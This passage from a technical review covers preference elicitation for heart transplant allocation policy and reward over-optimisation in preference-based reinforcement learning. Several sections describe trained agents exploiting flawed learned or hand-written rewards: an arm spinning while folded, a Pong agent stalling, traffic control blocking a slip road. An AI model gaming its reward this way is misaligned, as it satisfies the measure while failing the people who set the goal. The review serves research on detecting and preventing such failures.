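In the heart study, each query therefore showed two sets of yearly results, called outcome profiles. In one query, option B gained 10.4 years of life per donated heart and option A gained 9.7. Among patients who never received a heart, 67.4% survived their first year on the list under B and 53.5% under A. But B gave transplants to fewer patients within a year (75.2% against 77.1%) and to fewer patients from poor communities (57.2% against 62.6%). B was slightly better for patients who are biologically hard to match, and its hearts travelled 49 miles less on average. The screen also converted percentages into numbers of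 people, showing 692 fewer deaths and 95 fewer transplants a year under B. The person could choose A, B or "too close to call".

### Why the profiles are hypothetical

Neither option in a query has to be achievable. The algorithm rescales every outcome to a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and can combine the six scores in any proportions. The achievable results will change as medicine improves or the donor supply shifts, but the weights can be used to score the new possibilities without further questions.

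In *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*, Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu (2020) also ask people about outcomes, for kidney allocation, but aim to recommend one policy from a fixed set of simulated candidates. They can therefore stop asking as soon as one candidate is clearly good enough. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that a guarantee that the recommended policy is good enough generally fails once the set of candidates changes, while accurate weights on outcomes remain accurate.

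### How many questions the weights require

A utility function gives each profile a score. The heart study assumes that the score is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + … + w₆x₆, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

Zilberstein and colleagues justify this restriction with a theorem about utilities that only have to be monotone, meaning that improving one outcome never lowers the score. With such utilities, finding the profile with the highest combined score for two people can require an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, d. The proof uses profiles that do equally well on half the outcomes and score zero on the rest. Each person may find any collection of these profiles acceptable, and their view of one profile reveals nothing about the others. To find out whether there is a profile they both accept, they may have to exchange information about most of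 these profiles, of which there are 184,756 when d = 20. A query with three possible answers provides at most 1.6 bits, so a method that always finds the best profile needs exponentially many queries in the worst case.

With the study's six outcomes, however, the list has only 20 entries. The theorem is a good reason not to try to learn an arbitrary utility function over many outcomes, but it doesn't show that a more flexible function would have been impractical for six.

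Weighted sums need far fewer queries. If the weights must be accurate to within ε, there are roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) possibilities to tell apart. Q answers with three options each can distinguish at most 3^Q of them, so Q must be at least about (d−1)log₃(1/ε). A method that is always right therefore needs at least order

$$d \log(1/\epsilon)$$

queries. For d = 6 and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 14 before constants. Halving ε adds only about three more, whereas in REGIME's bound, which also grows with the number of features, it quadruples the number of labels. The difference arises largely because REGIME allows for a judge who makes random errors.

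It also matters who chooses the pairs. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove that an algorithm may be unable to recover the weights from pairs it didn't choose, even if every answer is correct. If one option in each pair is better on every attribute, every answer can be predicted without knowing the weights, so collecting more answers won't help.

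### Cutting away weights

The elicitation algorithm has two stages, both of which finish before any policy is optimised. The first uses cutting planes. It tracks all the weights that are consistent with the answers so far, and each new answer rules some out.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose three outcomes, life years, waitlist survival and short travel, have weights a, b and c. Because the weights add to 1, the possible combinations form a triangle with equal weights at its centre. The first query offers profile A, which scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5 on the three outcomes, and profile B, which scores 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5. The profiles would tie under equal weights. If the person prefers A, then 0.4a > 0.4b, so a must be larger than b, which rules out half the triangle.

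The algorithm then finds a new centre, the point in the remaining region that maximises the product of its distances from the triangle's three original sides and from the cut. Here it is about (0.59, 0.16, 0.25). The next two profiles, C and D, would almost tie under those weights. C scores 0.10 higher on life years, D scores 0.24 higher on travel, and they are equal on survival. If the person prefers D, then 0.24c > 0.10a, so c is more than 0.42 times a. After two answers, about 29% of the original triangle remains.

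Many pairs would tie at the centre, so the algorithm chooses one that tests the direction in which the remaining weights appear most uncertain. It also keeps the two profiles fairly similar, which avoids absurd choices such as a system with perfect survival and no transplants. Once the remaining region is small enough, any point in it is an acceptable estimate.

However, nobody can tell in advance how many cuts this will take. Zilberstein and colleagues found that when high accuracy is required, the method sometimes reaches a point where further answers barely shrink the region.

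### Sieving the profiles that are left

The second stage, iterative sieving, has a bound on the expected number of queries. Zilberstein and colleagues adapted it from *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025), which showed that comparisons can find the best of a very large set of options with few queries, even when the computation takes exponential time.

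Sieving looks for a person's favourite profile among millions of candidates spread over the possible mixes of outcomes. Because every candidate is a vector of length 1, the one with the highest weighted sum has its six scores in the same proportions as the weights, so finding the favourite reveals the weights.

In each round, the algorithm draws a small random sample of candidates and adds the best one found so far. The person ranks them by comparing two at a time, in the order merge sort sets. The algorithm then discards every candidate that the ranking implies is no better than the top one. For example, if a person would give up five points of transplant rate for one more year of life per heart, and their utility is a weighted sum, they would also give up ten points for two more years. The algorithm can make such deductions without asking more questions, and a standard optimisation program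 can check millions of candidates in seconds.

On average, a round removes at least half the candidates. There are about (1/ε)^d of them at the start, so the number of rounds is of order d log(1/ε). Each round sorts a sample whose size is also of order d log(1/ε). Multiplying the rounds by the cost of sorting gives an expected total of at most order

$$d^2 \log^2(1/\epsilon)\,\log\!\big(d\log(1/\epsilon)\big)$$

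queries. With d = 6 and ε = 0.05, this is about 930 before constants. In practice the method needs far fewer, partly because the cuts from the first stage rule out many candidates before sieving begins. The combined algorithm spends up to 30 queries on cuts and starts sieving only if the weights are still too uncertain.

The guarantee assumes error-free answers. When answers may be slightly wrong, their errors can add up in a deduction that combines many comparisons. The algorithm therefore limits how heavily a deduction may rely on the comparisons. This bounds the effect of the errors, but each round may then remove fewer candidates, and the query bound is no longer guaranteed to hold.

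Each query depends on earlier answers, so one person's queries can't all be written in advance. But unlike OPRIDE and Sim-OPRL, the algorithm doesn't have to train value functions or policies between queries. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos and Ye, 2020) studies both queries that depend on earlier answers and queries that are all fixed at the start, for choosing a housing policy.

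### Simulated judges with and without errors

Zilberstein and colleagues compared algorithms using a simulated judge with random weights on six outcomes, repeating each test 20 times with a limit of 250 queries. Random queries never reached the target accuracy. Sieving alone needed more than 100 queries at the stricter targets, and cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. The algorithm that combined them needed fewer queries than either alone. It also beat minimax regret, an older method that chooses questions to limit the worst possible loss from a wrong decision.

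The combined algorithm only roughly matched the algorithm by Ge and colleagues, which runs a binary search on one weight at a time and needs order d log(d/ε) queries, close to the theoretical minimum. But one wrong answer makes a binary search discard the half of the range that contains the true weight, and later queries never recover it. When the simulated judge made errors, the combined algorithm's estimates were 30% closer to the true weights than the binary search's.

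At the highest noise level, the combined algorithm's error was still just under 0.35, about seven times the target of 0.05. The comparison appears to use the version of the binary search designed for error-free answers. Ge and colleagues have another version that repeats each question many times and takes the majority answer. But if the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and utilities run from 0 to 1, their formula implies that this version needs more than 30,000 repeats per question at this accuracy, so it would be useless with people.

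### What 26 people answered

The researchers shared the survey with academic communities. Twenty-six people finished it; 14 had doctorates and 16 were 35 or younger. The researchers excluded another 22, who gave up after about eight queries on average. Zilberstein and colleagues note that 26 is comparable to the number of large heart transplant centres in the US, but the participants were not a sample of those centres' doctors or patients.

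The people who finished answered an average of 39.8 elicitation queries each, ranging from 17 to 74, for a total of about 1,035. The table gives the resulting weights and the measurement scale for each outcome.

| Outcome | Scale | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donated heart | 5–22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 50–100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
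| Transplants within a year of joining the list | 40–100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate in disadvantaged communities | 20–80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate for biologically hard-to-match patients | 20–80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Average distance a heart travels | 0–1,000 miles, lower is better | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each weight applies to the full range of its scale. Life years have a weight of 0.37 over 17 years, or about 0.022 per year, and waitlist survival has a weight of 0.28 over 50 percentage points, or about 0.0056 per point. On average, participants therefore valued one more year of life per heart about as much as four percentage points of waitlist survival. The hard-to-match group includes patients with blood type O. They receive transplants at roughly 0.56 times the rate of others, according to figures in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*, a study of urgent heart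 candidates.

The team averaged the participants' weights. Maximising the resulting utility is the same as maximising the participants' average utility, and if each participant's estimated weights are within ε of their true weights, the mean is within ε of the true mean. But the mean doesn't show that the participants disagreed considerably. For hard-to-match patients, the standard deviation of the weights is larger than the mean.

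This disagreement also affects how best to allocate queries. With only 26 people, the standard error of the mean weight on life years is about 0.03 (0.17/√26), even if each person's weight is known perfectly. Errors of up to 0.05 in individual weights would partly cancel in the average. If the goal is a policy for the whole population, asking more people fewer questions each would probably give a better estimate of the mean weight from the same total of 1,035 answers.

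### Testing the weighted sum

After the elicitation, each participant answered ten more randomly chosen queries. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers correctly, or 80.0% after leaving out the 12 that were too close to call. Accuracy rose to 93.6% when Zilberstein and colleagues also did not count wrong predictions as errors if the predicted utilities differed by no more than 0.1. That allowance is generous, because the optimised policy described below beats a much simpler one by only 0.011.

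Some of the errors arise because people answer inconsistently. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, participants gave their less common answer about 10–18% of the time, which no fixed set of weights could have predicted. On easy pairs, their answers were almost perfectly stable.

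A more basic objection is that people may not use weighted sums. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation and found that ten applied thresholds or other non-linear rules to patients' attributes. For instance, the number of children a patient has might matter to someone only up to a certain point. Four participants changed their minds during the interview.

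Zilberstein and colleagues tested the objection with language models, which can follow any rule a person describes. For each of the thirteen participants who had explained at least one choice in writing, they gave three models the person's explanations and earlier answers and had the models predict the ten held-out answers.

| Predictor | GPT-5.4 mini | Mistral 7B | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
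| Language model alone | 64.6% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Language model shown the learned weights | 72.3% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Weights for clear cases, language model for close ones | 74.6% | 77.7% | 77.7% |

The weighted sum alone scored 82.3% for the same people. It beat the best language model by four answers out of 130, so the two may be equally good. The result is still useful because a weighted sum is much easier to optimise and inspect. It would be more convincing if the team had also fitted a simple non-linear utility, such as one with thresholds, to the same answers, because a weak language model can miss a real threshold.

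### Optimising the policy

Once the weights were fixed, the team trained a policy on records from January to March 2019, adapting the method from *Learning Potentials*. The method first uses an integer program, which optimises over yes-or-no choices, to find the highest-utility allocation for each past period in hindsight, using data on every donor and patient in that period. A neural network then learns to make the same choices using only the information available when each heart arrived. Its training loss is the first step of the Plackett-Luce formula, with the patient chosen in hindsight as the winner and everyone else on the list as the alternatives.

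The problem has the form of a reinforcement-learning task in which the state is the waiting list, the action is the choice of a patient, and the elicited utility supplies the reward. But the optimiser learns by imitation rather than by trying actions and reinforcing those that earn more reward. The earlier paper contrasts its approach with reinforcement learning, which has struggled with organ allocation because rewards are sparse and simulations are slow and noisy. Imitation works here because the records list which hearts and patients arrived, and the simulation treats those arrivals as independent of the policy. A robot has no such record of what would have happened after each possible movement.

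Even for hearts, the assumption may fail once a new policy takes effect, because hospitals may change how they list patients. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* that policy optimisation should allow for such responses.

The team tested its policy on donors and patients from April to December 2019. The table shows monthly averages. The greedy policy always gives the heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years, and the hindsight optimum is calculated with knowledge of the future.

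| | Current policy | Greedy | Optimised | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waitlist survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplants within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
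| Elicited utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of hindsight optimum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy beats the current one on everything except distance. The headline ratios of 0.95 and 0.66 need careful interpretation, however, because they depend on where the scales start. Every policy gets about 0.21 from waitlist survival because that scale starts at 50% and survival is always near 87%. If the scale started at 87% and each point kept the same value, the two ratios would be about 0.90 and 0.39. The optimised policy closes 84% of the gap between the current policy and the hindsight optimum, a measure that doesn't depend on where the scales start.

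The greedy policy closes 77% of the gap without using any preference answers. Life years account for roughly nine tenths of the optimised policy's gain over the current one, and the greedy policy achieves all of that part of the gain. The elicited weights produced a smaller improvement, mainly by raising the transplant rate in disadvantaged communities from 60.8% to 66.2%. The preference answers also gave a reason for prioritising life years, whereas the greedy policy assumes that priority.

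### Would questions during optimisation have cost less?

The study shows that about 40 queries per person can be enough to learn a utility function with six weights without involving a policy. It can't show that separation saved any queries, because Zilberstein and colleagues compared their algorithm only with other ways of eliciting weights in advance, not with one that asked people about the results of policies while optimising them.

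The simulated results suggest where such a version might save queries. Waitlist survival has the second-largest weight, but it differed by only 0.3 percentage points across the four policies. If no achievable policy can change it much, its exact weight hardly affects which policy is best. A method that limited its queries to achievable outcomes could stop earlier and leave that weight uncertain. It might then need more answers later if a new treatment made survival easier to improve. Kidney simulations by Freedman and colleagues also hint that fewer queries could suffice, because the precise weights mattered little as long as they ranked the patient profiles in the same order.

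Asking about unachievable outcomes also makes the weighted sum a less reliable model of preferences. The example query compared survival rates of 53.5% and 67.4%, far below the 87% in the simulation. A person might care a great deal about survival when half the patients are dying and much less when most of them live. A weighted sum would apply the weight learned in the first situation to the second. Zilberstein and colleagues note that sieving can also run on a list of simulated policy results, which would keep the questions realistic but lose the general guarantee.

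Ge and colleagues also acknowledge a common criticism that artificial queries can be hard to understand. They reply that researchers have generated informative and readable examples for tasks such as text classification, and that needing fewer labels can justify the effort. The heart study showed counts of deaths and transplants on screen to try to make the profiles concrete. Even so, 22 of the 48 people who started the survey didn't finish it, though volunteers may leave an online survey for many reasons.

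Some values can't appear in yearly totals. A person may think it unfair to pass over someone who has waited for years, even if doing so improves all six outcomes. Zilberstein and colleagues would leave that choice to the optimiser unless this kind of fairness were added as a seventh outcome, and each added outcome requires more queries.

The 0.95 figure can't settle these objections, because it was calculated with the same weights used to train the policy. It could be just as high if those weights were wrong. A direct check would be to show participants the simulated results of the current, greedy and optimised policies, without labels, and ask which they prefer. Comparing all three pairs would take 78 more answers from the original 26 people.

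## Training a policy on a reward that is no longer corrected

After labelling ends, a two-phase method trains its policy on a fixed reward model, and nobody corrects the model's mistakes. This risk was mild in the heart transplant study, because its reward had only six weights. A neural network that scores a robot's behaviour has thousands of weights, and the labels constrain its output only for behaviour similar to what the judges saw.

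As a policy improves, its visitation distribution, meaning how often it reaches each state and action, moves away from the labelled segments. Training maximises the modelled reward, so it tends to find states and actions that the reward model scores far too highly. Over-optimisation has set in when the modelled reward keeps rising while the true quality falls.

### A car that learns to drive too fast

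Suppose people compare clips of a simulated car whose early policy never exceeds 20 km/h. Faster driving is better in all these clips, so the fitted model gives one point per 10 km/h. The true reward matches the model up to 40 km/h. Above that speed, the car starts to leave the road at bends, and the true reward falls by two points for every additional 10 km/h.

| Speed | Seen by judges | Modelled reward | True reward |
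|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 20 km/h | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 40 km/h | No | 4 | 4 |
| 60 km/h | No | 6 | 0 |
| 80 km/h | No | 8 | −4 |

The reward model ranks every pair of early clips correctly. Training the policy on it helps at first, doubling the true reward as the car speeds up from 20 to 40 km/h. Then the modelled reward climbs to 8 while the true reward drops to −4, leaving the final policy worse than the initial one.

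A single comparison of a clip at 40 km/h with one at 80 km/h would reveal the problem, while ten thousand more comparisons below 20 km/h would not, because the model would predict all of them correctly. The model gives the faster clip a 98% chance of being preferred, so the opposite answer would produce a loss of about 4 and change the model a lot. An interleaved method can collect this comparison once the car reaches those speeds.

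### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced this failure even with plenty of labels. They recorded an expert policy with different amounts of added noise, so the recordings varied widely in quality. A synthetic oracle labelled 52,326 pairs for each of three simulated tasks. They then fitted a reward model, froze it and trained policies on it, with three runs per task.

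| Task for a robot arm | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward was higher for the bad policies than for the good ones, so weak policy training can't explain these results. On the reaching task, the failed policy received a modelled reward of 45.0 and a true reward of −42.7, while the successful policy received 3.4 and −5.6. Under the failed policy, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The same reward model had correctly scored a recording of a folded arm below one of a successful reach.

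The feeding task shows how such an error arises. In most recordings the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and moving it further in that direction was nearly always an improvement. The model learned to reward the direction of movement instead of closeness to the mouth, so the trained robot carried the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

Tien and colleagues greatly improved the reaching policy by removing the arm's joint angles and speeds from the reward model's inputs, because the true reward didn't depend on them. This remedy requires no extra labels, but engineers have to know which inputs are irrelevant. They also found that the reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs poorly predicted the policy's quality, and in some cases a more accurate model produced a worse policy.

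### The 2017 test of early labels

Christiano and colleagues compared their usual system, which spread its queries through training, with a variant that made them all at the beginning. A synthetic oracle gave the answers, so human error did not affect the results. The simulated robot experiments used 700 labels and averaged results over five runs. The Atari experiments used 5,500 labels and averaged results over three runs, although a note in the appendix suggests that the variant with early labels received only 5,000.

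The variant did poorly. On Pong, a table-tennis game, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any. The agent played extremely long volleys, repeating the same sequence of movements indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Christiano and colleagues blamed changes in how often the agent visited different states during training, and concluded that human feedback generally "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

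This is good evidence against one form of separation. The early segments came from an untrained policy, which in Pong moves the paddle more or less at random. It often misses the ball, so its clips contain many examples of losing points and few of scoring, which would explain what the agent learned.

The 2017 test had no variant that explored deliberately before labelling, as PEBBLE and REGIME do, and none that used recordings of competent play. T-REX suggests that the choice of labelled behaviour matters. It also froze its reward before training the final policy, but it learned from recordings of an agent at successive stages of improvement, and it did well on most games. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but T-REX shows that a frozen reward can work on Atari when the labelled behaviour covers a wide range of skill. The 2017 test also put no limit on how far the policy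 could move from the labelled behaviour.

A decisive experiment would compare three ways of using the same number of labels: on an untrained policy's behaviour, on varied behaviour from an exploration phase, and on behaviour sampled throughout training. The 2017 paper tested only the first and third.

### Rewards that work for only one policy

Collecting labels during training can also leave gaps in the reward model's training data. On Atari, the 2017 system fitted its reward model to only the latest 3,000 labels, to give new behaviour enough weight. Labels on early behaviour eventually dropped out, and although the policy being trained no longer needed them, a new policy trained on the same reward model might.

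McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested whether rewards from an interleaved method can train a new policy. They trained a reward model together with a policy they call the sampler, then froze the reward model and used it to train a second policy, the relearner, from scratch.

Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run. Every run collected 2,000 synthetic labels in 50 batches, but the team varied how long the sampler trained between batches, from about 20,000 steps to about 160,000. Its total training therefore ranged from one to eight million steps. For each setting, the team learned ten reward models and trained five relearners on each.

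Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. In the eight-million-step runs, most of the labelled segments showed good running, while in the one-million-step runs they covered the whole range of quality more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model in the longer runs overfitted to good running and so gave poor guidance to a new policy, which starts by moving badly.

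The Pong and HalfCheetah failures suggest that a reward model needs training on both good and bad behaviour, because a policy that starts from scratch passes through both. The model's rewards can be wrong for good Pong play if it was trained mostly on bad play, and for bad HalfCheetah running if it was trained mostly on good running.

The team studied the cause more closely in a grid of 400 squares, divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in one half, the inside. The sampler soon stayed there, so few of the 2,500 labels covered the outside, and the reward model could assign almost any value to those squares. Sometimes it gave an outside square a higher reward than any inside square. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

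Averaging five reward networks removed the failures in this grid, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. Networks fitted to the same labels tend to make different errors where they have no data, so averaging lowers the false peaks. Averaging made little difference to the samplers, so evaluating only them would have missed both the failures and the improvement.

These failures don't occur in every task. In a smaller grid with a single goal, training the sampler for longer didn't harm the relearners, which did slightly better than their samplers. The tasks had simple rewards, and McKinney and colleagues warn that remedies that work at this scale may not work on harder problems.

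The finding matters for any claim that an elicited reward can be reused. If the reward model works only for the policy that learned alongside it, a second robot needs new labels, and the number of labels per policy doesn't fall. Two-phase training always tests whether a policy can learn from a frozen reward, because its final policy learns from one, while interleaved training can produce a good policy without this test. One successful policy still doesn't prove that the reward will suit a different robot or a stronger training algorithm.

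### Repairing a hand-written reward

Engineers can often write a reward that is roughly right, and may need labels only for its mistakes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) developed Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) to correct these mistakes, and tested whether the repaired rewards could train new policies.

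One of their tasks is to control a group of self-driving cars so that traffic flows well on a motorway. The hand-written reward is the average speed of the vehicles. A policy trained on it blocks a slip road, which keeps other cars from joining and slowing the traffic. PBRR leaves the hand-written reward in place and learns a correction g, so that the agent trains on

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

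where s′ is the state that follows action a in state s. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask a judge to compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers.
3. Fit g to all the labels so far.

The fit adds two penalties to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. One discourages changes to either trajectory's total when the hand-written reward already ranks the pair correctly. The other discourages changes to the preferred trajectory's total when the hand-written reward ranks the pair wrongly. Suppose the hand-written reward gives 10 to blocking the road and 6 to letting cars join, and the judge prefers letting them join. Raising the score for joining or lowering the score for blocking would reduce the Bradley-Terry loss, but the second penalty favours lowering the score for blocking. Both penalties fade as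 labels accumulate, in case the hand-written reward was too low somewhere.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used simulated judges on four tasks: traffic control, insulin dosing, pandemic lockdowns and watering tomatoes in a grid. After two rounds, PBRR beat every alternative on all the tasks except traffic, where it matched an interleaved method that learned its reward from scratch. Each round used many labels, with 361 for the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 for insulin dosing and 6,241 for lockdowns. PBRR also needs a starting reward that contains some information about the goal. When it started with a randomly initialised network on the tomato task, it didn't reach near-optimal performance.

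The interleaved method's results on the tomato task show that fresh labels don't prevent every error. Its first 1,800 labels included many pairs in which the judge preferred the trajectory that visited more tomatoes. The method learned to reward each entry into a tomato square, although the true reward counted only the first visit to each tomato. The resulting policy stayed in one tomato square, and the method's performance rose and fell as it received more labels.

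To test retraining, the researchers froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies with different random seeds. The new policies were close to optimal on traffic control, insulin dosing and lockdowns. When the researchers continued training for longer than they had during the repair, performance held steady or improved on traffic control and lockdowns but eventually fell on insulin dosing. They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

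PBRR may pass these tests more easily because it trains a new policy in every round instead of continuing with the last one. The labels can then correct errors that a new policy would make before it learns to behave well. But the insulin result limits how far engineers can reuse the reward. They may want to keep it while switching to a more powerful training algorithm, which could push the policy beyond the behaviour that the labels corrected.

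### Better predictions, similar policies

Many studies measure query savings on the reward model alone by counting the labels it needs to predict a judge's answers well. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, measured both prediction and policy performance, and the two measures gave different results.

Their method, PreferenceEKF, keeps track of how uncertain it is about the reward network's weights. Doing this for thousands of weights is expensive, so it first trains the network on eight labels, watches how the weights move, and keeps only 200 directions of movement. Each direction gets a number, and the method maintains an estimate μ of these numbers together with their uncertainty. After each answer it updates the estimate by

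$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{old}} + K(y - \hat y)$$

where y is the answer, ŷ is the predicted probability of that answer, and K is larger when the method is less certain. This is an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. The method then draws 100 plausible reward models from its estimate and picks the next query by information gain.

The filter is fast because it doesn't have to reprocess old labels. Learning from 60 queries took about 12 minutes, compared with 13 hours for the slowest of the four alternatives.

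Zhou and Biyik tested the methods on 12 offline tasks with simulated running robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. A synthetic oracle that sometimes made mistakes answered the 60 queries. Each model's score was the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer for unseen pairs. A perfect model scores 0 and one that always predicts 50% scores −0.69.

PreferenceEKF learned to predict answers in significantly fewer queries than three of the alternatives, including an ensemble, and in about as many as the method that took longest to run. In a separate test with five reward models per method, PreferenceEKF scored −0.22, the ensemble −0.52, and a method that randomly switches off parts of the network −0.77. These scores correspond to typical probabilities for the correct answer of 0.80, 0.59 and 0.46. With 100 models each, the gap between PreferenceEKF and the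 ensemble narrowed, with scores of −0.26 and −0.31.

Choosing queries carefully contributed little to PreferenceEKF's result, since the advantage over random queries wasn't statistically significant. But choosing queries by information gain helped the ensemble a lot.

Zhou and Biyik then trained policies on the reward models using the offline algorithm IQL, with five runs per task. Despite the clear differences in prediction, all the methods produced policies of similar quality, about as good as those trained on the true reward or slightly worse. Zhou and Biyik don't claim that PreferenceEKF produces better policies.

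A method that needs fewer labels to learn an accurate reward model may therefore not need fewer to train a good policy. If one method predicts answers well after 30 labels and another after 60, both might still need the same number, perhaps 20, to train a good policy. To find out, researchers would have to train policies after 10, 20, 30 labels and so on, and record when each method's policy stops improving. Tien and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which policies failed despite excellent predictions. Such mismatches can occur because prediction scores average over pairs that resemble the training data, while a policy is affected mainly by the reward in the states it might reach. One large error in those states can ruin the policy, while many errors elsewhere do no harm.

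Offline reinforcement learning further weakens the link between reward accuracy and policy quality, because it does well on many standard tasks even when the reward is zero everywhere. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that random rewards, and even true rewards with their signs reversed, often produced good policies too.

They attribute this to both the algorithms and the data. Offline algorithms avoid actions that might lead to states outside the data. In many datasets, recording stops when a robot falls or a trial fails, so the longest recordings show the best behaviour. An agent that tries to stay within the data for as long as possible will therefore often do the task well, even with a useless reward.

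In the subspace study, policies trained without reward information set a lower bound on performance in most tasks, so the reward usually had some effect. But a cautious algorithm can make a mediocre reward model look nearly as good as an accurate one, so real savings in queries may not show up in offline tasks of this kind. Li and colleagues suggest training with wrong rewards as a standard check to measure how much of a policy's performance comes from the recordings.

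### Keeping the policy close to the data

Engineers can reduce over-optimisation without merging the phases by keeping the policy near behaviour that the record covers. This makes the policy less likely to reach the reward model's errors, but it doesn't correct them.

*Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* (2025), the final version of the paper by Xu and colleagues, sets a hard limit on how far the agent can depart from the recorded behaviour. Its method, PRC, first fits a reward model and a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour. In each state, the imitation policy suggests an action, and the agent can adjust each dimension of that action by at most r. If the imitation policy suggests turning a joint with force 0.5 and r is 0.2, the agent can choose any force from 0.3 to 0.7. Reinforcement learning then searches only these adjustments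 for the highest modelled reward, which is easier than searching the full range of actions.

Xu and colleagues tested PRC on nine datasets for three simulated robots. The table gives the average of the scores they report, on a scale where an expert gets about 100.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Offline algorithm with the true reward | 81 |
| PRC | 74 |
| Offline algorithm with the learned reward | 65 |
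| Inverse Preference Learning | 61 |
| Learned reward with a penalty for departing from imitation | 59 |
| Learned reward with no restriction | 58 |
| Imitation alone | 49 |

The usual penalty was barely better than no restriction, while the hard limit helped considerably. In the examples shown, modelled and true performance followed the same trend during training with PRC, but sometimes moved in opposite directions with the penalty or no restriction. However, the penalty scored higher than PRC on one dataset for a hopping robot, 53 to 47, although PRC's results varied widely there.

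These scores are for the best policy each method found at any point in training. Identifying that policy requires the true reward, which someone with only preference labels wouldn't have. Reporting the best policy also hides over-optimisation, because a policy that improves and then collapses is scored at its peak. PRC's practical advantage may therefore be larger than it appears in the table.

The method has several drawbacks. Engineers have to choose r, and a value that is too small leaves little room for improvement, while one that is too large lets the policy exploit the reward model again. The second phase also needs a simulator or a real environment to train the agent in, unlike methods that train on the record alone. Each experiment used a million labelled pairs, which would take a person more than 1,100 hours to label at four seconds per comparison. The results therefore show how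 to use a reward model safely, but not that few labels are enough.

The limit also assumes that actions near the suggested one are common in the record. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy fitted to their average may steer straight at it. Limiting each action also doesn't guarantee that the policy stays in familiar states. Li and colleagues point out that a series of actions from the record can lead to states outside the record, for instance when someone stopped recording just before an accident.

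A softer approach, called pessimism, subtracts a penalty that grows with uncertainty. The agent then trains on

$$\hat r(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)$$

where Γ is large for actions that the record rarely contains. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates the reason with a choice among several options. An option that appears only a few times may have a high average by luck, and a program that picks the highest average can choose it over a good option with plenty of data. Suppose one option averages 0.80 over 1,000 trials and another averages 0.95 over two. With a penalty of 1 divided by the square root of the number of trials, their scores become 0.77 and 0.24, and the program makes the safer choice.

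*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even when their true value is high. In the car example, if the penalty grows by 1.5 points for every 10 km/h above 20 while the modelled reward grows by only 1 point, the car stays at 20 km/h and earns half of what it could at 40. If the penalty grows by 0.5 points instead, the car still accelerates to 80. No constant rate makes 40 km/h the best choice, because the labels don't show where the road becomes dangerous.

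Pessimism also needs a good measure of uncertainty. One option is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, as *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does for language models. This takes extra computation and fails when all the models make the same mistake. Every model fitted to the slow clips of the car would predict that faster is better, so the lowest score would still rise with speed. OPRIDE, by Yang, Hu and colleagues, relies on disagreement between models in the same way when it applies a lower discount to steps with uncertain value.

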